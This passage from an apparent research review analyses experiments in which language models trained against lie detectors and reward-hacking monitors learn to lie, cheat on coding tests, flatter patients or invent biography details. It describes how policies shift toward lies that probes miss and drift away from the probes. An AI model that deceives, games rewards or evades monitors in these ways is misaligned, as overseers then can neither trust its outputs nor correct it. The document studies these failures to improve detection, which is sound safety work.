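P(lie chosen) = exp(reward of lie) / (exp(reward of lie) + exp(reward of truth)).

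An uncaught lie scores one point higher than the truth, so it wins about 73 percent of the time. A caught lie scores two points lower than the truth and wins about 12 percent. Cundy and Gleave print 5 percent for the caught lie, but Hollinsworth and colleagues, who use the same rewards, give 12. The 5 percent is probably a slip, because the formula yields that figure for a gap of three points, which is the gap between a caught lie and an uncaught one.

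A false alarm does not change these labels, because either labeller would give a truthful answer a 1. (It would change them in SOLiD-Defer, the variant without careful review.) The sweep therefore isolates the effect of the TPR and could not have revealed any harm to the policy from a high false positive rate.

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers from the labelled pairs to get the reference model. They then either ran DPO on the pairs or trained a reward model on them and ran GRPO against it, with eight answers per prompt. Both methods start from the same labels, so any difference between the resulting policies comes from the algorithm.

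### GRPO and DPO across the sweep

With GRPO, the policy lied in more than 85 percent of its answers when the detector's TPR was below about 0.75, and was mostly honest when the TPR was above 0.9. The original Llama model lied in 22 percent of its answers on the same task, so the same procedure made the model either more honest or much less honest, depending on the detector's threshold.

The drop is steep, but its location is uncertain. Cundy and Gleave put it at about 0.75 in one place, 0.7 in another and 0.6 in an appendix. They grouped the runs into bins five points wide and ran as few as two seeds per setting. A developer shouldn't read much into the difference between TPRs of 0.7 and 0.8.

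The training detector missed most of the lies, so this is evasion and not just lying in spite of the detector. But the evasion was fairly shallow. In Cundy and Gleave's detector scores for a policy trained at a TPR of 57 percent, nearly all answers fell below the training threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. An auditor could have caught many of these lies by lowering the same detector's threshold and accepting more false alarms.

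As the TPR fell, the rate of lying with DPO rose gradually but stayed under 25 percent at realistic settings. The table lists three trained policies alongside the share of training pairs in which the lie is preferred. That share, calculated from the label probabilities, is roughly 0.73 − 0.61 × TPR.

| Method | Detector's TPR | Pairs in which the lie wins | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
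| GRPO | 0.57 | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 0.82 | 23% | 15% |

The DPO policy lies about as often as the labels favour lies, the pattern Cundy and Gleave found across their DPO runs. The GRPO policies lie either almost always or almost never. At a TPR of 0.57, the truthful answer is still preferred in most pairs, yet the GRPO policy almost always lies.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since only GRPO gives the policy feedback on its own lies. A DPO policy can learn from the fixed pairs that lies are often preferred, but it has trouble learning which lies are preferred.

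Cundy and Gleave recommend methods that explore less, such as DPO, but they also note that DPO generally trains worse models than methods that learn from the policy's own samples. Results on DolusChat can't show this drawback because the dataset has no measure of how good an honest answer is, so they aren't enough to conclude that developers should just use DPO.

### When lying should have stopped paying

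In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the average reward of a lie. With their numbers it is

2 × (1 − TPR) − 1 × TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR.

The paper doesn't give the break-even point, but it follows from the rewards. Telling the truth has a reward of 1 and lying has an expected reward of 2 − 3 × TPR, so lying has the higher expected reward when the TPR is below one third. Youden's J doesn't affect this, because false alarms don't lower the reward for the truth. The reward model is trained only on the labels, not on these rewards, so the threshold moves slightly, and lies win fewer than half of their pairs once the TPR is above 0.38.

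That answer applies to a policy that lies at random, regardless of which lies the detector will catch. Such a policy should have stopped lying at every setting in the sweep, since none of the detectors was that weak. At a TPR of 0.75, the average lie in the data earns −0.25, 1.25 points less than the truth.

The policies trained around that level still lied, so their lies must have been harder to detect than the average lie in the data. If the reward model scored these lies even roughly correctly, the detector would have caught fewer than about a third of them, although it caught three quarters of the lies in the data. The policies had shifted to the kinds of lie that the detector misses. Before training, a developer measures the TPR on lies from other sources (here, the models that wrote DolusChat). That TPR can be more than double the rate at which the same detector, at the same threshold,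 catches the trained policy's lies.

A sensitive detector doesn't remove the incentive to tell lies it misses, but it makes examples of those lies scarce. Of the 58,500 lies in the training pairs, the detector misses about 25,000 at a TPR of 0.57, 14,600 at 0.75, 2,900 at 0.95 and fewer than 600 at 0.99. The reward model has to use these examples and their noisy labels to learn what sets uncaught lies apart. Cundy and Gleave think it mostly fails to learn this at high TPRs, and that this is why the policy stays honest.

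If they are right, the safe TPR would rise with more preference data or with a reward model that learns more from the same data. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to raise it.

The same appendix compares SOLiD with random spot checks, in which the developer carefully reviews the same number of answers but picks them by chance. Random checks have no blind spots for the policy to find, so one third really is the break-even point here. Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies, and a detector with a TPR of 80 percent flags so many of them that the same number of reviews would cover about 46 percent of all answers. In theory, checking that many at random is enough to remove the incentive to lie, though Cundy and Gleave didn't train a policy this way.

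The detector does better than random checking when lies are rare. Suppose only one answer in ten is a lie and the developer uses a lower-effort detector with the same TPR, trained on 300 lies. The same effort spent on random checks would cover only about 15 percent of answers, and the average lie would earn about 1.5, more than the truth. With the detector, the average lie would still earn −0.4. Cundy and Gleave add the condition that the policy must not learn to fool the detector, which it did at low TPRs.

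### A stronger reward model

Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model directly on the true rewards to see what a better reward model would do. Its training data showed explicitly whether the detector had caught each lie, while the ordinary reward model had to infer this from which answer was preferred. The two would agree given unlimited data, but the one trained on true rewards learns faster from limited data, so it can stand in for a more capable reward model.

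Policies trained with the stronger reward model were more deceptive at a given TPR. Cundy and Gleave report that policies became honest above a TPR of about 0.6 with the ordinary reward model and about 0.75 with the stronger one.

They also measured how often the stronger model identified lies that the detector had missed. It almost never did at a TPR near 100 percent. It identified about 35 percent of them at a TPR of 88 percent, 55 percent at a TPR of 70 percent, and 70 percent at a TPR of about 60 percent. As the TPR fell from 88 to 70 percent, the policy's rate of lying rose from about 25 percent to about 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a moderate improvement in the reward model alone explains a nearly fourfold rise in lying.

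A small change in the reward model might greatly increase how often the policy lies, because the direction of GRPO training depends on which answers score higher, however small the gap. If the change moves the scores of lies from slightly below those of truthful answers to slightly above them, training makes lies more common at every step until they dominate. That would also explain why the main curve is so steep. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

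### The KL penalty

All the GRPO runs in the main sweep used the same KL coefficient, β = 0.1. Cundy and Gleave then fixed the threshold and varied β at two settings.

β strongly affected the rate of lying at a TPR of about 70 percent, but mattered much less at about 90 percent. At the lower TPR, around 90 percent of the answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell steeply with stronger penalties. With DPO, Cundy and Gleave varied β only at the higher TPR, and the policy lied in under 10 percent of its answers even when the penalty was extremely weak.

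The two GRPO results fit the account above. At the lower TPR, the reward model has learned to favour uncaught lies, and the penalty keeps the policy near a reference model that mostly tells the truth. At the higher TPR, the reward model hasn't learned this, so the penalty has less lying to prevent. The very weak penalties also damaged the answers more obviously. At β = 0.001, the answers all followed a single template, so a developer who read a few would have noticed something wrong without a lie detector.

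So the drop occurs at a TPR of 0.75 only for β = 0.1, and a weaker penalty would presumably move it to a higher TPR. This matters because developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values of β. Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether penalties as strong as theirs are practical at the largest scale.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw no clear trend with size. Larger models' activations separate lies from truth more cleanly, so a detector with the same false positive rate catches more lies. But larger models also make better reward models, which should help the policy find the lies that still get through.

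Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the comparison to Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used the same data and rewards, set the TPR at values between 60 and 99 percent, and trained with CISPO, a variant of GRPO. The main change was in the KL penalty. A fixed β lets some models move much further from the reference model than others, so they used a controller that adjusted β throughout training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15.

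The paper's main measure is the share of all answers that are deceptive and missed by the detector at a fixed threshold, regardless of the threshold used in training. At a training TPR of 0.99, this share fell from 34 percent for the 1B Llama model to 14 percent for the 405B one. Detected lies were uncommon at high TPRs, so the drop mostly reflects greater honesty rather than lies that were easier to catch.

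The trend is weaker at lower TPRs. For Llama, it is clear at a TPR of 0.8 or more, even without the 405B model. Below that, it is only marginally significant and depends on the 405B model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues could train only once per setting. For Qwen, there is no significant trend at a TPR of 0.7 or less. Larger models seem easier to keep honest when the detector is sensitive, but there is no good evidence that size makes up for an insensitive detector.

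Lying also increased less abruptly as the TPR fell than in the earlier experiment. At a TPR of 0.7, the 8B policy lied in 57.5 percent of its answers, by the instructions Cundy and Gleave had given their judge, GPT-4o. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the difference: the KL controller and the reward model, which they trained for two passes over the data instead of four. When they repeated their Llama runs with a fixed β, the rates of uncaught lies were almost the same, so the shorter reward-model training seems the more likely cause. A reward model with less training would have learned less about which lies the detector misses.

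The measured rate of lying depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote stricter instructions that also count misleading omissions, and under these the same 8B policy lied in 74 percent of its answers. A person checked the 33 answers on which the two versions disagreed and agreed with the stricter one in 28 cases. The gap between the two versions was much smaller for the model before training. Cundy and Gleave's figures for trained policies, including the 8 percent at a TPR of 0.95, are therefore probably too low. The shape of the curve is the same with either version.

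### From the detector to the policy

The detector affects the policy only through the data, so Hollinsworth and colleagues could check the steps in between. They measured the probability that the reward model scores a random uncaught lie above a random honest answer. A value above 0.5 means that the reward model usually scores the lie higher, which pushes the policy towards uncaught lies.

The reward model's preference for uncaught lies fell as the detector's TPR rose, as one would expect if the reward model had fewer of them to learn from. Policies also lied less when this preference was weaker, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 for the Llama models and 0.73 to 0.94 for the Qwen models. The TPR therefore affects the policy through the reward model's preference.

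But it doesn't explain the effect of size. At TPRs of 0.8 and below, larger reward models favoured uncaught lies more strongly than smaller models did, and at higher TPRs size made no clear difference. On that basis alone, larger policies should have lied at least as much as smaller ones.

The reference model also matters. Because of the KL constraint, a reference model that lies a lot tends to produce a policy that lies a lot. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted regressions in fourteen groups of runs, with the reward model's preference and the reference model's rate of uncaught lies as predictors. Both had positive coefficients in every group. In twelve groups, the data weren't enough to tell which effect was larger, and in the other two the reward model's effect was larger.

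Larger reference models lied less, which seems to have more than offset their reward models' stronger preference for undetected lies. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers around 80 percent of the time and the largest less than 20 percent. Some of these answers were probably mistakes, because small models often make up details that aren't in the conversation, and the judge can't easily distinguish these from lies. Part of the fall from 34 to 14 percent may therefore reflect fewer mistakes rather than a better response to the detector. But the reference models don't explain the whole fall, because at TPRs of 0.9 and above the larger models ended up with fewer undetected lies than their reference models.

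These regressions are observational. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't vary the honesty of the reference model on its own, and model size could affect both predictors and the result. Some of the groups were also so small that finding no difference is only weak evidence that none exists. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

The reference model also depends on the detector, because the developer first fine-tunes it on the preferred answer from each pair. With a lower TPR, more of those answers are lies. In Cundy and Gleave's runs this stage hardly affected the rate of lying, but the 8B reference model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained at a TPR of 0.7 lied in 47 percent of its answers, compared with 30 percent for the original model. A strong KL penalty would keep the policy close to a model that already lies this often, so it is worth measuring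 the reference model's honesty before relying on the penalty.

### Limits of the setting

In a summary of their work, Hollinsworth and colleagues describe DolusChat as "somewhat contrived". The conversation always contains the facts that expose the lie, so a monitor that only reads the text can spot it easily. A probe would be most useful when the text does not reveal the lie, and neither experiment covers such cases.

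The labelling is artificial too. Every pair contains a truthful answer and a lie, whereas real preference data mostly compare answers that differ in other ways. The simulated cheap labeller prefers an uncaught lie 73 percent of the time however clumsy the lie is, so a policy gains nothing by lying more persuasively. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter on other data but say the exact TPR at which policies turn deceptive will probably differ. Neither group studied reasoning models. A KL divergence of 0.15 may also be less than the most aggressive training runs allow.

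There is also some doubt about what the probe detects. Contradicting the system prompt makes an answer false, but it doesn't show that the model knows the answer is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many of the models trained for testing lie detectors don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both good and bad detection results hard to interpret.

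I think the most serious limit concerns the TPR itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues also had Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers, usually by adding an instruction to deceive, though in a minority of cases the model deceived without being told to. The detector separated the instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9 percent of the spontaneous lies from the 8B model and 2 percent of those from the 70B model. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle and some disclosed the awkward fact nearly as plainly as the truthful answer did.

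Other work supports this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-weight models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were simply prompted to spot lies. Changing the data can also raise the false positive rate sharply, which makes a sensitive threshold harder to keep. A developer who measures a TPR of 90 percent on lies written on request may be training with a much lower TPR.

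## Sensitivity sweeps with a penalty in the reward

The preference-labelling sweeps measured only the effect of the true positive rate. Wong and colleagues put the detector in the reward, where false alarms also lower the policy's score. In the coding task, they varied the threshold and the size and form of the penalty. They then applied what they had learned to two other tasks, changing several things at once.

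### Three tasks that a model can game

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in all three tasks and switched off its written reasoning. They ran each set-up with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems. Their KL coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of the value in Cundy and Gleave's main sweep. The two values aren't strictly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but Wong and colleagues' policy was probably much freer to change.

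The coding task has a loophole that lets a wrong program register as passing. A run counts as hacking once cheating answers outnumber correct ones or the model stops doing the task.

In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions, and each patient adds a leading question that suggests an answer. Half of these suggestions are wrong. A response that matches a physician's reference answer earns 1.0, and a wrong response that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The half credit imitates a grader who likes agreeable answers. At the start of training, the model is right only about a quarter of the time, so when the suggestion is wrong, an honest attempt earns about 0.25 on average, while agreeing earns 0.5. Without a detector, the model becomes more sycophantic, meaning it agrees more often with patients who are wrong.

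In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. Other language models split the paragraph into checkable claims and compare them with the person's Wikipedia entry. The reward mainly combines a detail score (the number of claims, up to 15), a correctness score (the share of claims that the entry supports) and a quality score. Detail counts double, and the model learns to exploit this by filling the paragraph with invented specifics. A biography counts as hacked if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20.

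Each task had a probe trained on other data: examples of deception for coding, sycophancy for medicine and hallucination for biographies. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. Its prompt described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. In the standard set-up, the penalty for a flag was as large as the reward for a correct answer.

Most coding runs still ended in hacking with this standard penalty. The model solved slightly more problems after training against the judge than it had before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe.

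### Monitor reward dominance

To compare different penalties on one scale, Wong and colleagues defined monitor reward dominance, the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward:

dominance = average over the first 20 steps of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|).

In the coding task, the format reward is the 0.5 points for code that compiles. They varied the dominance in three ways:

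- **Form.** The penalty was either all or nothing (thresholded) or proportional to the detector's score (progressive). Dropping flagged answers instead gives the policy the least information about the detector.
- **Weight.** The full penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the 3.0 points for a correct program.
- **Threshold.** The probe had nominal false positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. The judge returns only whole-number scores, which allow fewer settings.

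Cheating has hardly begun in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties in this average fall on honest answers. For a thresholded penalty of weight w and an honest solve rate s, the dominance is roughly

3w × FPR / (0.5 + 3s).

Dominance at that stage therefore mostly measures false alarms. A detector that flagged a random half of all answers would have a dominance of about 1.4 at the standard weight, but it would not help honest work earn more reward than cheating. Dominance was a useful scale in this sweep because the changes that increased it, a larger weight or a lower threshold, also increased the average penalty for cheating.

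### The measured operating points

The next table compares the coding detectors with the break-even rule, under which cheating earns less reward than honest work when J exceeds (1 − s) / w. The two earn the same reward when the weight w equals (1 − s) / J. The last column shows the result of the dominance formula at the standard weight and a solve rate of 20 percent.

| Detector setting | Recall (TPR) | FPR on the task | J | Break-even weight, s = 0.20 | Break-even weight, s = 0.35 | Estimated dominance |
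|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, nominal FPR 1% | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.02 |
| Probe, nominal FPR 5% | 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| Probe, nominal FPR 10% | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.48 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.08 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 0.67 | 0.035 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

At the standard penalty weight of 1, none of these settings makes honest work earn more reward than dishonest work, even once the model solves 35 percent of the problems, though the judge then comes very close. At a weight of 2, honest work earns more under every setting except the probe at its highest threshold, which would need a weight of more than 5.

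The rule also fits the success of the probe that Wong and colleagues trained on examples of this particular cheat. Its J was about 0.87, which under the rule is enough to suppress cheating at the standard weight even when the model solves only 20 percent of the problems. The probe suppressed cheating on the three seeds that had supplied its training examples and on seven new ones.

The rule is less accurate at the lowest threshold. Wong and colleagues found less hacking as they increased recall, including in runs at the standard weight, where the average cheat should still have earned more than honest work. The likely reason is that detection shrinks the advantage of cheating before eliminating it. At a solve rate of 20 percent, cheating earns 2.4 points more than honest work when there is no detector, and about 2.0, 1.2 and 0.95 points more at the three thresholds. A smaller advantage weakens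 the incentive to take up the cheat when the policy first comes across it. That may also be why easier problems led to less hacking in the unmonitored coding runs.

On these figures, raising the penalty weight works better than lowering the threshold. Moving the probe from the middle threshold to the lowest reduces the advantage of cheating by about 0.2 points and quadruples the false positive rate. Doubling the weight at the middle threshold removes the advantage, with an estimated dominance of about 0.5, half that of the lowest threshold at the standard weight. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend high recall and a high false positive rate. One argument for their advice is that the arithmetic assumes a constant TPR. If the policy moves towards cheats that score just below the middle threshold, a heavier penalty won't deter them because the probe doesn't flag them, but a lower threshold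 might catch them.

### Why weak penalties failed

Low detector recall was as ineffective as a low penalty weight. The model learned the hack despite the penalties, and it did not evade the detector before or while learning it.

The policy had no need to hide its cheating in either case, because it could do very well by cheating openly. At half weight, even a caught cheat earns more than the average honest answer. At the highest threshold and the standard weight, a caught cheat earns just 0.5 points, but the probe catches only 13 percent of cheats, so the average cheat loses 0.4 of its 3.5 points.

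A developer might choose a light penalty, hoping to discourage cheating without teaching the model to evade the detector. In these runs, the light penalty avoided teaching evasion only because the model had nothing to gain from it. A detector that still works at the end of training at least lets the developer see the problem.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer figures for the effect of the penalty's weight. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with 8 to 16 seeds per setting. An answer earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost the detector's score, which ran from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight, λ. They compared two detectors, both without thresholds. HackTrace reads the activations the model computes while writing the code. The self-report probe adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, then reads the activations.

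| λ | Cheating among passing answers, HackTrace | Cheating among passing answers, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 82–91% | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 16% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 2–4% |

The break-even rule roughly predicts where the change occurs. With a near-perfect detector, a caught cheat earns 1 − λ and a failed honest attempt earns 0, so the cheat earns more at λ = 0.5, the same at λ = 1, and less above that. The runs at 0.5 and 1 included problems with faulty tests that only a cheat could pass, and on those problems λ had to exceed 1 to make cheating worse than failing honestly. The runs at λ = 2 didn't include these problems, which may exaggerate the drop between 1 and 2, although the faulty problems made little difference at λ = 10.

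At λ = 1, the outcome also depended on the detector and the length of training. When Jiang and colleagues continued those runs to 360 steps, cheating fell to zero with HackTrace and rose to 51 percent with the self-report probe.

A large penalty did not stop cheating when the detector had an obvious blind spot. Jiang and colleagues also used a classifier based on word frequencies, at λ = 10. Its AUC on the policy's own passing answers fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually scored cheats below honest answers. Cheating returned, reaching 46 percent of passing answers in training. HackTrace, which was not used in those runs, flagged 96 percent of these cheats.

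In these experiments, the penalties suppressed cheating that the prompt allowed, whereas Qwen3-4B discovered its loophole during training. Under the prompt, printing the expected outputs for the example inputs counted as success. Without such a prompt, the model cheated in under 1 percent of its answers.

### Less hacking, more drift

Across the detector settings in the coding task, Wong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between dominance and the share of runs that hacked. In the probe runs, they found a correlation of −0.24 between dominance and representation drift. Since negative drift means lower probe scores, greater dominance went with less hacking and more evasion of the probe.

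Dominance is associated with about 42 percent of the variation in hacking and 6 percent of the variation in drift, based on the squared correlations. Collapsed runs may account for part of the link with drift. When the penalty was progressive and had double weight, 40 percent of runs collapsed into useless answers. Runs that collapsed against a probe had an average drift of −0.62, far larger than under the standard probe penalty. A few such runs at the high end of the dominance scale could produce much of a correlation this weak.

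Even so, heavy pressure isn't the only cause of drift. The probe trained on examples of the cheat suppressed hacking on the seven new seeds but still drifted by −0.32 on average. It didn't drift on the three seeds that had supplied its examples, but a developer normally can't get examples from the same run the probe will be used in, because that requires running the same training twice.

The drift was also fairly local. Wong and colleagues trained probes on five of the model's 36 layers but used only the layer 22 probe for the penalty. Scores fell strongly at that layer and somewhat at layer 18, did not change at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A spare probe at a distant layer might therefore keep working after the training probe fails, but it would still miss any cheats that both probes scored low from the start.

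### The medical and biography tasks

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues lowered the thresholds and, at the same time, replaced hard problems with easier ones and switched to a more capable judge. For the probes, they also dropped flagged answers instead of penalizing them. The table shows how much hacking on test prompts changed relative to training without a detector, for both probes before and after these changes. The "before" row for medicine uses the setting labelled 10% FPR, apparently the one used in the standard runs.

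| Probe | Recall | FPR | J | Change in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, before | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | none |
| Medical, after | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −22.4 points |
| Biography, before | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | none |
| Biography, after | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −9 points |

The improved medical probe flagged nearly half of the acceptable answers, but sycophancy still fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance was only 1.2 points lower than without a detector. This is the best evidence here for tolerating a high false positive rate, although dropping an honest answer does less damage than penalizing it.

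The standard medical probe failed for the same reason as the weak penalties in coding. When the patient's suggestion is wrong, agreeing earns 0.5 and an honest attempt earns s on average, where s is the model's accuracy. With a penalty of 1.0, the detector needs a J above 0.5 − s for an honest attempt to earn more than agreeing. At the starting accuracy of 25 percent, this threshold is 0.25, about three times the probe's J.

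The improved result doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, though. At the start of training, the model answered 56 percent of the easier medical questions correctly, so an honest attempt already earned more reward on average than agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Wong and colleagues removed the changes one at a time and found that each had contributed. The judge did slightly better than the probe, cutting sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

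In the biography task, the improved probe barely helped because it caught only about 30 percent of the invented biographies that the policy began to write during training. If it still flagged 32 percent of acceptable biographies, its J had fallen to about zero, and it was removing honest and hacked biographies at about the same rate. Before training, its J had been higher than the medical probe's, so anyone choosing between the two by that figure would have picked the wrong one. Using easier problems and dropping flagged answers made the result slightly worse in this task.

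Changing the threshold could hardly have made this probe useful. Lowering it from 0.81 to 0.68 had raised recall by only 6 points on the developer's test data. Wong and colleagues don't report a lower threshold, but with an AUC of 0.68, any large gain in recall would have added many false alarms.

The biography judge gives the clearest evidence for a lower threshold outside coding. The standard judge had no effect on hacking, while the improved one, which was more capable and had a lower threshold, cut hacking by 86.2 points and suppressed it completely. Removing either change undid much of this reduction, so neither was enough alone.

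Without a detector, the policies' paragraphs had an average detail score of 0.96 (more than 14 claims each) and a correctness score of 0.11. With the improved probe, the scores were 0.88 and 0.11. With the improved judge, they were 0.40 and 0.32, much closer to the 0.37 and 0.49 of a model trained without the loophole. All the correctness scores are probably somewhat too low, because the checker was given only the beginning of each Wikipedia entry and counted anything it couldn't confirm there as unsupported.

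Wong and colleagues chose the final probe thresholds for both tasks using labelled examples of the hack, which a developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't have. They suggest instead setting the threshold from the false positive rate in the first 15 to 20 steps, when there is little hacking to distort the measurement. That would at least avoid the gap between nominal and measured rates in the coding task.

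In the abstract of an earlier version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Wong and colleagues wrote that better designs cut hacking in these two tasks from 70–100 percent to 0. In the November 2026 version, they claim that hacking returns to pre-training levels in some set-ups, which is more consistent with the results of the biography probe.

### Ten seeds of a small model

Ten runs per setting are enough to distinguish a detector that nearly always fails from one that nearly always works. If no run in ten hacks, the true rate could still be as high as 31 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. The difference between two runs in ten and eight in ten is statistically significant by the usual test, but the difference between three and seven isn't. It is therefore fairly certain that weak penalties fail and the specialized coding probe works for this model and task,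 but the exact order of the settings in between is uncertain.

The correlations pool data from many settings, but all of those settings use the same base model, the same set of coding problems and a small number of detectors. Running more seeds would not show whether another model finds the blind spots sooner. Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training and that probes for them may be harder to train.

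Two experiments with larger models suggest that penalties can reduce cheating, although neither varied a threshold. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with their strongest penalty for 120 steps, and cheating among passing answers fell from 96 to 4 percent. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on another coding task with loopholes. They prepared their detectors on text from a different model, before the policy had learned to cheat. They penalized flagged passages and also withheld the reward for passing the tests from heavily flagged answers. Hacking stayed low in all three seeds over 720 steps, and the model solved more held-out problems without hacking than it did when trained without a detector.

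The detectors in both experiments were much more accurate than Wong and colleagues' coding probe. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main detector flagged every hacked answer in a test set of 553 answers. It also raised 14 false alarms, but ten of those answers contained passages about exploiting the tests. After 720 steps of penalized training, it still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of known hacks run through the trained model, so drift had not disabled it. An ordinary linear probe suppressed hacking about as well, but it detected the known hacks less reliably after training.

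The effect also depended on how the penalty entered training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the detector's score directly to the training objective, so that training could calculate at each update which changes to the activations would lower the score. By step 720, known hacks no longer set off the detector's original alarm. When the penalty is in the reward instead, the policy learns only which answers scored badly, and in this larger model that left the detector usable.

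## What false alarms cost

In the medical task, a probe that flagged nearly half of the acceptable answers left the policy almost as accurate as before. Whether a developer can tolerate so many false alarms in other tasks depends on what a flag triggers. If it sends the answer to a reviewer, a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time. If it lowers the answer's label or reward, training treats a good answer as a bad one. False alarms also create an incentive for an honest policy to change whatever sets off the detector.

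### Labour

Suppose a policy produces 100,000 responses, of which 1 percent are bad, and the detector has a TPR of 90 percent. It catches 900 of the 1,000 bad responses. The number of false alarms depends on what fraction of the 99,000 good responses it wrongly flags.

| FPR | Bad responses flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Flags that are correct | Reviews per bad response caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
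| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% | 12 |

The last column follows from

reviews per catch = 1 + (FPR × acceptable responses) / (TPR × bad responses).

Even the worst detector in the table is much better than picking responses at random. It sends 10,800 responses to review and finds 900 bad ones, while a random sample of that size would contain about 108. But reviewing its 9,900 false alarms would cost almost ten million dollars at a thousand dollars each, the low end of Cundy's estimate for checking a coding agent's transcript.

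The average also understates how many reviews each additional catch requires. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the TPR from 80 to 90 percent and the FPR from 1 to 10 percent. The developer catches 100 more bad responses but needs 9,010 more reviews, about 90 for each additional catch.

As training reduces the share of bad responses, each catch takes more reviews. If the share falls to 0.1 percent, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent catches 90 of the 100 bad responses in a set of 100,000 and raises 999 false alarms, so each catch takes about 12 reviews instead of 2. The total number of reviews falls by less than half, because most of the remaining reviews are of good responses.

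The lie-detector experiments can't show this problem, because half of the responses in DolusChat are lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues used about 55,000 pairs for training. At a TPR of 90 percent, their best detector for Llama would flag nearly 50,000 lies and only about 165 truthful answers for a developer to review.

### Wrong labels

A developer can avoid reviewing flagged answers by rejecting them all. Cundy and Gleave proposed this as SOLiD-Defer, a variant of their labelling scheme. In the standard scheme, a truthful answer gets a reward of 1 even if the detector flags it, but in SOLiD-Defer a flagged truthful answer gets −1, the same as a flagged lie.

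The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these probabilities that the label favours the lie:

| Truthful answer | Lie | Lie preferred, standard scheme | Lie preferred, SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Caught | 12% | 12% |
| Not flagged | Missed | 73% | 73% |
| Flagged | Caught | 12% | 50% |
| Flagged | Missed | 73% | 95% |

The two schemes differ only when the detector flags a truthful answer. An accurate detector rarely does this, so the labels are almost identical. At a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 0.3 percent, the share of pairs that favour the lie rises from 18.0 to 18.1 percent, assuming the flags on the two answers are independent.

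When Hollinsworth and colleagues used a detector trained on DolusChat itself, SOLiD-Defer matched full review. With either scheme, about 10 to 20 percent of the policy's answers were undetected lies once the TPR reached 90 percent. The results were noisier at lower TPRs.

Another test of SOLiD-Defer used a less accurate detector trained on a different dataset. For the 8B Llama model, this detector's false positive rate reached roughly 50 percent at a true positive rate of 99 percent. Even then, the policy was no more deceptive than with full review.

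That result is harder to explain. With these error rates, the share of pairs that favour the lie rises from about 13 percent under full review to 31 percent under SOLiD-Defer. In the standard scheme, a detector with a TPR of about 68 percent would produce the same share. Policies trained with detectors near that TPR lied in more than half of their answers.

This is probably because missed lies and false alarms lead to wrong labels in different pairs. When the TPR is 68 percent, many of the wrong labels favour lies that the detector misses, and the reward model can learn what those lies have in common. When the TPR is 99 percent, almost every false alarm falls in a pair whose lie the detector has also caught. Both answers then have a reward of −1 and the label is random, so the reward model can't learn from it which lies escape detection.

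The average rewards also still favour honesty. Under SOLiD-Defer they are

truth: 1 − 2 × FPR

lie: 2 − 3 × TPR,

so the truth earns more whenever 3 × TPR − 2 × FPR is greater than 1. In the test with the less accurate detector, the average truthful answer earned about 0 and the average lie about −1. At a TPR of 90 percent, the FPR would have to exceed 85 percent before the average lie earned more.

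These averages are less reassuring if the policy finds the kinds of lies the detector misses. A missed lie earns 2 however many false alarms there are, but an FPR of 50 percent lowers the average reward for the truth from 1 to 0, which doubles the gain from telling a missed lie. In this test, the reward model had only about 550 missed lies in its training pairs to learn from. A high FPR with a moderate TPR would be more dangerous, but the test didn't cover that combination.

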